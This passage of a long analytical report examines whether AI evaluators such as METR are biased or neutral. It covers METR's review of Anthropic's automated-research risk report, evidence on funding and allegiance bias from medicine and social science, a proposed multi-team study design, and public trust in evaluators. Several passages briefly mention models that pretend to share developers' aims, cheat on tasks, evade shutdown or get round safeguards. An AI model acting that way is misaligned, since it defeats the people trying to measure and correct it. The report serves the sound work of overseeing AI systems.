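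METR assessed that claim in a companion document, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. It also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

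In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In November, it disputed part of Anthropic's conclusion itself, just before a share sale that could be the largest ever. An evaluator anxious to protect Anthropic would probably have avoided a public disagreement at that point. But the disagreement wasn't a complete surprise to investors, because Anthropic's own filing for the sale said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.

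Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives two conditions for crossing the threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating that research rather than to compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met both conditions.

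METR's figures make the second condition fairly easy to meet, because "plausibly" is a low bar and AI could account for much less than 80% of the acceleration and still meet it. Whether the first is met is less clear, because the estimate of 1.9 is just below two and its confidence interval extends well to either side. Anthropic's fastest sustained rate before AI helped much may also have been higher than its average rate before October 2025, which would make the threshold harder to reach.

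The threshold is also easy to confuse with the comparison in Benzinga's account. If Anthropic's research pace is now 2 and would have been 1.2 without AI, then AI has made its research about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic could therefore be right that AI hasn't yet doubled the speed of its research, and Cotra could also be right that the company has crossed the threshold.

According to 80,000 Hours, by the time Anthropic reaches this point, it plans to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor all AI development inside the company.

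### How people reacted

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In his post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

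The second reason is a good one if METR is right. A description of what doubled one company's pace could help its rivals do the same, which would increase the danger METR is worried about. But a company that cared only about its profits would make the same redactions and could give the same reason. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and supports a suggestion to subpoena it. Confidential readers with no ties to METR or Anthropic could check the reasoning without publishing the redacted details.

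McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would share its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy. That analysis can correct METR's mistakes and may disclose figures METR had to leave out. But agreement between the two would add less support than it might seem to, because both rely on Anthropic's data and METR worked closely with Anthropic's researchers.

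Cotra's reaction was more alarmed, and some readers could easily mistake it for METR's official view because she works there. She did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, and she stressed that her opinions were her own. Greenblatt helped with her modelling, and Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and METR's Hjalmar Wijk commented on the post. They know the subject very well, but a sceptic might have questioned different assumptions.

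Mowshowitz called the situation "rather grim" but changed his mind only slightly, because he had already expected something similar. Other people's surprise surprised him more than the situation did.

METR's interviews also fit Dean Ball's milder view that Anthropic has reached only weak recursion. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that this could soon change.

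A more determined sceptic could argue that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, that the index favours tasks AI companies train for, and that something other than AI explains half of the remaining increase in pace. If the true pace is 1.3 times the old one and AI caused half of the increase, AI has added only 15% to Anthropic's former rate of progress. If the pace is three times the old one and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI has added 160%. METR considers the 15% scenario less likely than its own estimate, but a sceptic can believe it without accusing METR of inventing or distorting anything.

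## What study would show whether belief biases the measurements?

In the best test, several teams with opposed expectations would write down what they expect to find, then measure the same AI models on the same tasks. If the teams that expect high scores consistently report higher ones than the other teams, their beliefs are probably affecting the results. Nobody appears to have published such a test of AI evaluators. Researchers in medicine and the social sciences have studied their own biases in similar ways. They have fairly strong evidence that industry funding is associated with results that suit the funder, but the evidence that researchers' beliefs affect results is weaker and more disputed.

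### Money and allegiance in medicine

Drug trials are the closest parallel to the accusation that evaluators go easy on companies. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, compared studies funded by a treatment's manufacturer with studies funded by others. Industry-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the treatment worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The standard checks for weak methods couldn't explain the difference. The conclusions of industry-funded studies also matched their results less often, which is a good reason to check an evaluator's public summaries as well as its data.

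More recent trials show a similar pattern. According to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. This doesn't prove that anyone distorted a measurement. A company can honestly get good results by testing only the drugs it expects to work, or by comparing them with a weak alternative. A public analysis plan doesn't prevent either practice, and results favoured the sponsor about as often in trials with such a plan (89%) as in those without one (88%).

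The accusation of alarmism is more like what psychotherapy researchers call allegiance, a personal belief that one treatment is better than others. Therapists tend to practise methods they believe in, and the people who test a therapy have often helped to develop it. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* lists several ways allegiance could affect a trial, including poor training of therapists, the investigator's enthusiasm and a failure to publish disappointing results. Blinding can't solve the problem, because therapists always know which therapy they are giving.

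Allegiance can also affect how well researchers deliver a treatment they don't believe in. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, a meta-analysis of trials of humanistic therapy, found that many of the researchers favoured a rival treatment and that many trials used a version of humanistic therapy that was not a genuine treatment. It cites an earlier analysis in which supportive therapy for depression was as effective as other therapies once the analysts accounted for allegiance. Similarly, an evaluator who doubts a model can do much might give it poor tools, stop after a few attempts and sincerely report that it failed.

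One solution in psychotherapy is the allegiance-controlled trial, in which each therapy's supporters plan and supervise its use. In AI evaluation, people who expect a model to do well would try to bring out its best performance, and sceptics would look for successes that shouldn't count.

### Many teams, one data set

Medical comparisons usually involve different trials of different treatments, so the researchers' influence is hard to separate from everything else. Social scientists have isolated that influence more cleanly by giving many teams the same data and the same question.

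In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Their estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for these players to almost three times the odds. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or height. Neither their expertise nor other analysts' ratings of their work explained much of the variation in results.

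The organisers also asked each team's leader how likely the effect was, once before the team saw the data and three more times during the project. The correlation between the leaders' initial beliefs and their teams' final results was only 0.14. For their beliefs when they submitted their final reports, it was 0.43. The leaders seem to have changed their minds to fit their results, which Silberzahn and colleagues considered more consistent with sensible learning than with confirmation bias.

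An evaluation study should therefore record beliefs before anyone sees a result. If METR's staff expect rapid progress today, that may be partly because their own measurements have shown it. With only 29 teams, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.14 runs from −0.25 to 0.49, so initial beliefs could have had a moderate influence in either direction.

*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) is a larger study in which 73 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Their results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Breznau and colleagues observed each team's work closely and expected this to explain far more of the variation than earlier studies had. But the teams' recorded choices explained very little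 of it, and their beliefs and skills didn't explain it either.

Some of the variation probably arose because the teams answered different questions. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that the teams could choose between several measures of immigration and six measures of support, covering areas as different as health care and housing. An AI evaluation study would have the same problem if one team measured what a model can do in a single attempt and another measured what it can do in ten.

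### A disputed link between ideology and results

*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, January 2026) re-examined the immigration data and reached a different conclusion about beliefs. Before the 2022 analysis began, the organisers had asked participants whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Teams who favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support for social programmes, and teams who opposed it tended to find the reverse. The adjusted gap between the two groups was 0.085 (standard error 0.031), enough to move a team from the 16th percentile of all results to the 63rd.

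The 2022 analysis could have missed this because it held the teams' statistical choices constant. Suppose that opponents of immigration tend to choose a method that gives negative results. A comparison of supporters and opponents who used the same method will then find no difference, even though ideology affected the results through the choice of method. Borjas and Breznau calculated that combinations of just five choices, such as which countries to include, accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. If people who expect strong models build better scaffolds for them, a study of evaluators that adjusted for scaffold quality would hide the effect of that expectation.

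However, the finding may not hold up. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, report that a coding error effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, and that the effect of ideology is no longer statistically significant once they correct it. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a sympathetic account of their work, the original analysis compared teams within categories based on their academic disciplines, and each of the four teams was alone in its category, so it couldn't be compared with any other. Auspurg and Brüderl also tried 81 reasonable alternatives to the original analysis and found no significant effect in any.

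Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the claim of a coding error is simply false and that they see no reason to correct their conclusions. The dispute is unresolved, but the critics have the stronger case so far. Without adjustments, the average results of the two groups hardly differed (0.014 for supporters of immigration and −0.019 for opponents), and only nine of the 71 teams were opponents. The effect could still be real, but a result that depends this much on how the analysts define a discipline is weak evidence for it.

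There is better evidence that beliefs affect how researchers judge other people's work. Borjas and Breznau describe an older experiment in which psychologists reviewed one of two manuscripts about student activists. The manuscripts were identical except that one concluded the activists had higher well-being than other students and the other concluded they had lower. Left-leaning psychologists gave higher ratings to the manuscript that favoured the activists. Because the organisers assigned the manuscripts at random, only the conclusion could explain the difference. The same design would work well for AI evaluation.

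### Two camps on AI risk

Opponents can also design a test together before they know the result, which is called an adversarial collaboration. In spring 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The worried participants were all experts in the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended them.

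According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the typical worried participant's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% during the project. The typical sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

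Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement either. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the long-term risk. The answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute traces much of the disagreement to broader views of the world. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought about what has happened to less intelligent species when more intelligent ones arrived. The worried group also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did.

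One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Theory mostly didn't persuade the sceptics, but they said real demonstrations would change their minds. This makes any bias at METR more serious, because METR supplies the kind of evidence sceptics say they would accept. They would have more reason to accept it if people who shared their doubts had helped collect it.

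Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at almost all economically important cognitive work by 2100, with typical estimates of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the worried group. Recruiting one team that feared catastrophe and one that didn't could therefore produce two teams that expected the same test scores, whereas a test for measurement bias needs teams that expect different ones.

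### A test for AI evaluators

The study could recruit METR and teams with no connection to it, and use three or four released models from different companies. METR has to take part because otherwise the study might show that belief biases some evaluators without showing whether it biases METR.

Before seeing any results, each participant would predict every model's pass rate and time horizon. They would also estimate how soon AI will automate AI research and how likely a catastrophe is, and disclose any ties to the companies. An independent organiser would keep the answers sealed until the end. The predicted scores would be the main measure of belief, and the other answers would show whether fear of catastrophe has a separate influence.

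The teams would then test the models in two rounds. In the first, each team would use its own scaffold and prompts, with the same budget for engineers' time and computing. Each would submit its analysis plan in advance, including how it would treat cheating by the models. Changing only the treatment of cheating moved METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 11 hours to more than 270. In the second round, all the teams would follow a common plan they had negotiated.

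The second round is necessary because, as Silberzahn and colleagues point out, fixing analysis plans in advance wouldn't have made their teams agree. Registering a plan stops people from changing their method after seeing the result, but a sceptic and a believer can still register different methods. If the gap between the camps disappears when everyone follows the common plan, it came from the choice of method. If it remains, the teams are probably carrying out the same instructions differently.

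The people who score the runs shouldn't know which model or team produced them. Software can score many tasks, but people still have to decide whether a model cheated or whether a faulty task should count. Before they see the records, an assistant would remove the names of models and companies. Some graders might still recognise a model's style, so the organisers should ask them to guess which model it was and check whether they do better than chance. This kind of blinding is easier for AI evaluators than for psychotherapists, because a grader doesn't need to know whose work it is.

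The organisers could also test the effect of expectations directly, using the same method as the identical manuscripts. They would randomly split the graders into two groups and give both the same runs, telling one group that the runs came from the newest Claude model and the other that they came from an old model from another company. The graders would have agreed beforehand that some labels might be false. If a doubtful run passed more often with the newer model's name on it, the label would have caused the difference. The test would cover only expectations about particular runs, because nobody can randomly assign lifelong beliefs about AI.

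Finally, the organisers would publish all the plans, predictions and runs, including failed runs and those that a team wanted to exclude. They might have to withhold the text of METR's private tasks, but they could publish the scores and let an outside reviewer read what they withheld.

### What each result would mean

A gap between the camps' results would show that expectations matter, but not who is wrong. If the believers report a horizon of 12 hours and the sceptics report eight, the believers may have scored too generously or the sceptics may have failed to elicit the model's full ability. The study therefore needs some runs with a known score. A panel with members from both camps could examine the code from a hundred difficult runs by hand and agree on the scores in advance, and the organisers could then mix those runs in with the rest.

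| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Teams that expect high scores report longer horizons for every company's models, and pass runs that the panel failed | Bias towards alarm |
| Teams that expect low scores report shorter horizons, and fail runs that the panel passed | Bias towards scepticism |
| Teams with ties to a company find its models less dangerous, but only when they know whose models they are | Leniency |
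| The camps differ no more than like-minded teams do, and the estimate is precise enough to exclude a gap that matters | Neither, at the steps tested |

A company may be happy to advertise a long horizon because it shows how capable its models are. A test for leniency should therefore include results a company would rather not see, such as how often a model gets round its safeguards.

Differences in skill would be hard to rule out as another explanation. Engineers who are good at getting results from models may expect high scores because they know how to get them. They would then both predict and find higher scores without any bias. The common plan would remove most of this advantage. The organisers could also have believers and sceptics exchange scaffolds, so that each group runs the other's software. If whichever group runs the believers' software gets the high scores, skill or effort in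 building it is a better explanation than biased scoring.

The teams would also know that others were watching, so they would probably be more careful than usual. Silberzahn and colleagues note that their analysts expected their work to become public and had little need for a significant result. Finding no bias would therefore be weaker evidence about ordinary reports written to a deadline. METR could help by letting blinded graders from both camps rescore a random sample of its old runs, which it produced before anyone had planned the study.

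### How many tasks?

If two teams test a model on the same tasks, each task gives a pair of results. Tasks that both teams pass or both fail reveal no difference between them, so the calculation depends on how often they disagree. Let *p* be the share of tasks on which the teams disagree, and *d* the difference between their pass rates. The number of tasks needed is about

*n* ≈ (1.96√*p* + 0.84√(*p* − *d*²))² / *d*²

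The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*.

Suppose the teams disagree on 20% of tasks and their pass rates differ by five percentage points. On 12.5% of tasks, one team records a pass and the other a failure, and on 7.5% the reverse happens. The formula gives (0.877 + 0.373)² / 0.0025, or about 625 tasks. METR's revised collection has 228, which is enough to detect only a difference of about eight points or more.

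To see how much that matters, imagine a collection with task lengths spread evenly over ten doublings, from one minute to about 17 hours. If a model's horizon doubles, it can do roughly another tenth of the tasks, so its pass rate rises by about ten points. A difference in pass rates can then be translated into a difference in time horizons:

| Difference in pass rates | Tasks needed | Ratio of the two time horizons |
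|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,740 | 1.2 |
| 5 points | 625 | 1.4 |
| 8 points | 243 | 1.7 |
| 10 points | 155 | 2 |

A study using METR's present collection of tasks could therefore easily miss the effect of a belief that lengthened every horizon by half. It would need about 330 tasks to reliably detect the bias in the earlier example, where a 10% bias at each of five steps makes a horizon 1.6 times too long.

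These numbers are probably too low. A model's results vary between runs, so even two teams using identical methods would disagree on some tasks. If the teams disagreed on 30% of tasks instead of 20%, detecting a difference of five points would take about 940 tasks. Running each model several times on each task would reduce this noise. Related tasks also raise the number needed. A model that fails one crossword puzzle will often fail the next, so 20 crossword puzzles provide less information than 20 unrelated tasks.

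It would help to choose tasks near the limit of each model's ability. The three-second tasks could hardly reveal a bias, because a strong model will almost always identify a shell script correctly, whoever is testing it. The organisers should choose the range of tasks from earlier results and fix it before the study starts.

The study must also include enough tasks for a finding of no difference to be informative. If two teams disagreed on 20% of 228 tasks but had equal pass rates, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in pass rates would still extend about six percentage points either side of zero. With 625 tasks, it would extend about 3.5 points either side. The organisers should say in advance how large a difference would matter, because otherwise METR's defenders could present a small, inconclusive study as proof of neutrality.

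### Why two teams aren't enough

A study with one team on each side couldn't separate the effect of belief from the effects of other differences between the teams, even with 10,000 tasks. If METR reported a higher score than a team of sceptics at a university, the reason could be METR's expectations, its more experienced engineers or a bug in the university's software. Adding tasks would give a more precise estimate of the gap between those two teams, but wouldn't show which of these caused it.

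The study needs several teams on each side, so that it can compare the gap between the camps with the ordinary variation within them. If *s* is the standard deviation of pass rates among like-minded teams, the number of teams needed on each side is roughly

*k* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

If like-minded teams typically vary by four points, detecting a five-point gap between the camps takes about ten teams on each side. If they vary by only two points, three might be enough, although the formula underestimates the number needed when there are so few teams. The wide range of answers in Silberzahn and colleagues' study suggests that organisers shouldn't assume the smaller variation. A pilot with two like-minded teams on each side would give a rough estimate of the variation before anyone paid for the full study.

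Recruiting ten capable teams of sceptics might be harder than paying for them. People who doubt that AI can do much have less reason to spend years learning how to test it, and a study that used weak sceptical teams couldn't separate the effects of scepticism from those of inexperience. The organisers could instead recruit software testing firms and university laboratories with a wide range of expectations, and check whether the teams' predictions correlate with their findings.

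The labelling experiment avoids most of these problems because it randomises expectations among individual graders. It could start with a few dozen programmers and a few hundred runs. It would test only the scoring, but it would be the cheapest way to find out whether expectations affect any part of the process.

### What could be done now

Anyone could organise a many-analyst study of METR's published data. Teams would state their expectations, then choose a curve, calculate horizons and draw a trend. Several outsiders have reanalysed these data, but nobody recorded the analysts' expectations first or selected analysts to represent opposing views. Most analysts have also seen METR's chart and know roughly what trend it shows. An organiser could make that knowledge less useful by hiding the models' names, multiplying every task length by the same number, and telling the teams that number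 only after they submit their answers.

Teams could also test released models on METR's public tasks and on new ones written for the study. They would have to pay for computing and for people to attempt the tasks, but wouldn't need a company's permission to see anything confidential. New tasks would have another advantage, since no model could have seen them in training. To use METR's private tasks, the teams would need METR's cooperation and would have to keep the tasks secret.

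A second group can check measurements based on unreleased models or private company records only if the company gives it access. To test METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration, Anthropic could give the full evidence to two or three people who had predicted a much lower figure, and have them write down their own estimates before reading METR's. Estimates near 80% would make METR's figure much more convincing even if the evidence stayed secret, while estimates near 30% would show that the figure depended heavily on who was judging.

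### Testing the choice of questions

The proposed study would not show whether belief distorts what evaluators decide to measure, because every team gets the same tasks. If those tasks exaggerated AI's general ability, they would mislead all the teams equally. Breznau and colleagues similarly gave their teams a hypothesis, and did not learn why researchers had been studying immigration and social policy.

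In a separate experiment, researchers could give teams with different expectations the same budget and ask each to design a test of how close AI is to automating AI research. The teams would submit their lists of tasks before running any models. A neutral team would then run the same models on all the lists, with the same scaffold and scoring rules. If the believers' tasks gave a horizon of ten hours and the sceptics' tasks gave one hour, the choice of tasks would affect the result far more than any scoring error.

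Neither list would necessarily be wrong. The sceptics might include negotiations over computing budgets because researchers have to conduct them, while the believers might leave them out because they think AI could speed up research without them. To settle whether a list is representative, the teams would have to agree on what it should represent. They could, for instance, draw a random sample from the work that AI researchers recorded over several months. That would work for a claim about AI research in general, but it wouldn't settle whether AI research was the right thing to measure, because that depends on which dangers people most want to know about.

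## Who regards the evaluators as neutral, and what changes that judgement?

Some White House officials distrust the evaluators because of their ties to the leading AI companies. Much of the AI safety community trusts the evaluators but not the terms the companies give them. Most Americans want independent experts to test AI, but probably few could name an organisation that does it. Experiments in other fields suggest that visible ties lower trust even in sound work, although clear evidence of quality can outweigh this effect.

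### Washington

Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Axios, 18 September) that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the top AI companies. The officials are anonymous, so readers can't tell how senior they are or how many colleagues agree with them. One White House official told Curi that the companies should first agree on what they want, and that they are free to slow down their own models if they are so worried. An administration that prefers self-regulation has little need for a trusted evaluator and some reason to doubt one whose findings might support regulation.

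The distrust began before METR became well known. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of "fear-mongering" to win favourable rules. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Clark and Amodei sincerely believed their warnings. But Anthropic's vouching for METR will hardly reassure an official who agrees with Sacks.

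In August, Congress began asking why the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's own evaluator, had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). California wants mandatory AI audits, but state lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Many of them may therefore form their first impression of METR from a dispute about its social ties.

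### The investigator married to Paul Christiano

In the most specific complaint, Curi reported that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. According to the Foundation's announcement, Christiano also sits on the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI and is a non-voting observer on the company's own board. A METR spokesperson replied that he joined the Foundation's board after the investigation ended.

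That answers the charge that the investigator was examining a company while their spouse helped govern it. It doesn't show whether Christiano and the Foundation were already discussing the post, and boards usually talk to candidates for some time before announcing them. METR could clear this up by stating when the investigator first heard about the possible appointment. Christiano had also led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so the connection to the company wasn't new.

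It is hard to say whether the marriage would bias a finding for or against OpenAI. A director responsible for safety might want OpenAI to look well run, or might welcome a harsh report that helped him demand changes.

The tie matters more for future work, because METR agreed in November to assess OpenAI again. An American auditor can't examine a listed company if their spouse sits on its board. METR should likewise keep this investigator off the new assessment, whatever it concludes about the earlier one.

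Critics who want the government to replace METR would still find Christiano at the government's evaluation centre, where he remains a senior technical adviser. He will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This is the right precaution, but it deprives a very small centre of one of its most experienced people in the work it exists to do.

### The companies, their critics and the safety community

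Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how a test can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. According to Clubic, it put this expertise first among its four requirements, ahead of independence, access and the freedom to publish. Its remaining concern is leaks, so it withholds details of model architecture because METR's staff may also work with other companies. METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects also can't see the embedded team's work.

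A company's approval is weak evidence of an evaluator's neutrality, because a company can choose evaluators for accepting its terms. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four. Under the evaluators' own standard, at least 20 are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms".

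The safety community largely shares this complaint, as Mowshowitz's reaction to OpenAI's agreements showed. He reports, for example, that Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. Members of this community know the evaluators' work well, but they also know many of the evaluators personally, so their endorsement won't persuade anyone who distrusts the whole community.

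From the left, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reaches the same verdict as The Blaze, but it objects to OpenAI's control rather than METR's supposed values. In many cases, the company approves the individual researchers and chooses which employees they can speak to. The article also points out that the Hugging Face investigators spent only six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's. Those limits would also have affected an investigator with no ties to anyone.

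Academics tend to question the evaluators' methods and funding. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC who would pay the evaluators. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's arrangement will produce meaningful oversight. Cutting all of METR's links with effective altruism would not resolve these doubts.

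### The public

American polls consistently show support for independent experts, but the pollsters' questions differ a lot:

- A Gallup survey, described by Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, asked who should test AI systems before release.
- The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 people whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety.
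- Fathom's *AI Governance* asked whom people trusted to govern AI. The survey had 2,036 respondents, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*.
- Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked 1,690 people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety.

| Survey | Answers |
|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
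| Future of Life Institute | University researchers were among the most trusted; one in five people trusted nobody |
| Fathom | Independent experts 71%, technology companies 61%, federal agencies 51%, elected officials 37% |
| Verasight | Government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough to say 56% |

None of these surveys asked about METR or any other evaluator by name. They measure support for "independent experts" in general, and respondents might not count METR among them. The sponsors also have their own interests. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, and Fathom lobbies for a system of independent verification bodies.

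Small changes in a question's wording seem to affect how much trust people report. Fathom found that 61% trusted technology companies to govern AI, yet 74% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac published its results in September, after a summer of security incidents, so those incidents may explain part of the gap. Trust in the experts Fathom asked about has risen since its previous report, Fathom (2025), which put it at 56%. But trust in technology companies also rose, from 50% to 61%, so the increase is poor evidence that evaluators have been earning people's trust.

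Knowing more about AI doesn't necessarily make people more trusting. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 26% of the people who knew most about what AI can do trusted nobody for guidance.

Party loyalty could also affect whether people regard the evaluators as neutral. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reports that AI is not yet a polarised issue, but its survey of 2,519 adults found that Democrats and Republicans differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Which party has more confidence in the government can also change. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI.

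### What experiments show about trust

The most useful experiment comes from medicine. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, sent 503 American internal medicine specialists summaries of trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied each trial's rigour and its funding statement, which named a drug company, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the government's medical research agency) or was absent.

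The physicians recognised good methods. Their odds of being more willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a highly rigorous trial as after a moderately rigorous one. But compared with no funding statement, disclosed company funding lowered the odds of a favourable answer by 37% for the trial's rigour, 29% for confidence in its results and 32% for willingness to prescribe. Compared with NIH funding, it lowered the odds of willingness to prescribe by 48%. If half of a group of physicians would prescribe a drug after an NIH-funded trial, about a third would do so after an otherwise identical company-funded trial.

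Company funding lowered physicians' trust in trials at every level of rigour. This worried Kesselheim and colleagues, who argued that a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its methods (Petrie-Flom Center, 2012). NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) sides with the physicians, and the Cochrane review's findings about company-funded studies give their scepticism some support.

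The experiment applies only partly to AI. Free use of a company's models is a weaker tie than payment for a whole trial. The physicians also knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding, which may have made them more suspicious than usual. More importantly, they could see how each trial worked, while readers of METR's heavily redacted November report on Anthropic have to rely much more on their opinion of METR.

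One experiment is more encouraging for evaluators who speak out. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), Kotcher and colleagues showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a report of a finding to a call for a specific policy. The scientist's credibility remained high in five of the six groups, including one in which he called for limits on carbon emissions from power plants. It fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations.

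So a METR researcher who says that AI could be catastrophic won't necessarily lose the public's trust, but supporting a particular policy might be riskier. The experiment tested only one statement by a scientist unknown to the participants, so it doesn't show what happens when newspapers spend weeks describing an evaluator as part of a movement.

Knowing who is behind a proposal can change people's opinion of it. Verasight asked about a proposal to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund, and told a random half of respondents that it came from Senator Bernie Sanders. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that his name reduced support from 69% to 64% overall, and from 59% to 48% among Republicans. The overall drop could plausibly be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the drop among Republicans. Hearing "effective altruism"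 or "Anthropic" before a METR result could have a similar effect on some audiences, but people may judge measurements differently from policy proposals, and nobody seems to have tested this.

Disclosing a tie doesn't show people how much weight to give it. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* cites earlier research finding that patients in clinical trials may not benefit from disclosures because they can't judge their relevance. METR's readers are often in the same position. NPR quotes METR's disclosure that some people directly involved in one project had "close personal relationships" with AI company staff. A reader who doesn't know what those people did can ignore the warning or discount the whole report, and neither is a good response.

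### Would another kind of evaluator do better?

Replacing METR would exchange its ties for other ones:

| Alternative | Ties of its own | Likely gap in expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting and consulting firms | Other business with the AI companies | How the newest models behave and how they might deceive a tester |
| Defence contractors | Government contracts and commercial clients | How AI companies train their models |
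| Government institutes | The administration in power | Too few specialists, too little money |
| Rival AI companies | Competition for the same customers | Little, but they can't safely see each other's secrets |
| Academics | Sometimes company grants, computing or jobs | Experience with unreleased models and company systems |

In mid-September, Anthropic announced an embedded evaluation partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, which also works with another part of Anthropic to promote the company's AI tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this potential conflict of interest. Accenture has no known attachment to predictions of catastrophe, so it might reassure The Blaze, but it has a more direct financial reason than METR to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

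Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI for its clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing tests focus on performance and neglect issues such as how often a model's code creates security weaknesses. A company with that outlook could add something METR's time horizon leaves out, but it would also be criticising a product it hopes to replace.

A government institute has the strongest claim to public authority, but the American one is weak. Now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, it has no permanent leader and a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. METR's new commitments in the first half of 2026 alone came to seven times the American centre's annual budget, though they may cover several years. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the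 centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre could soften its findings to suit the technology industry.

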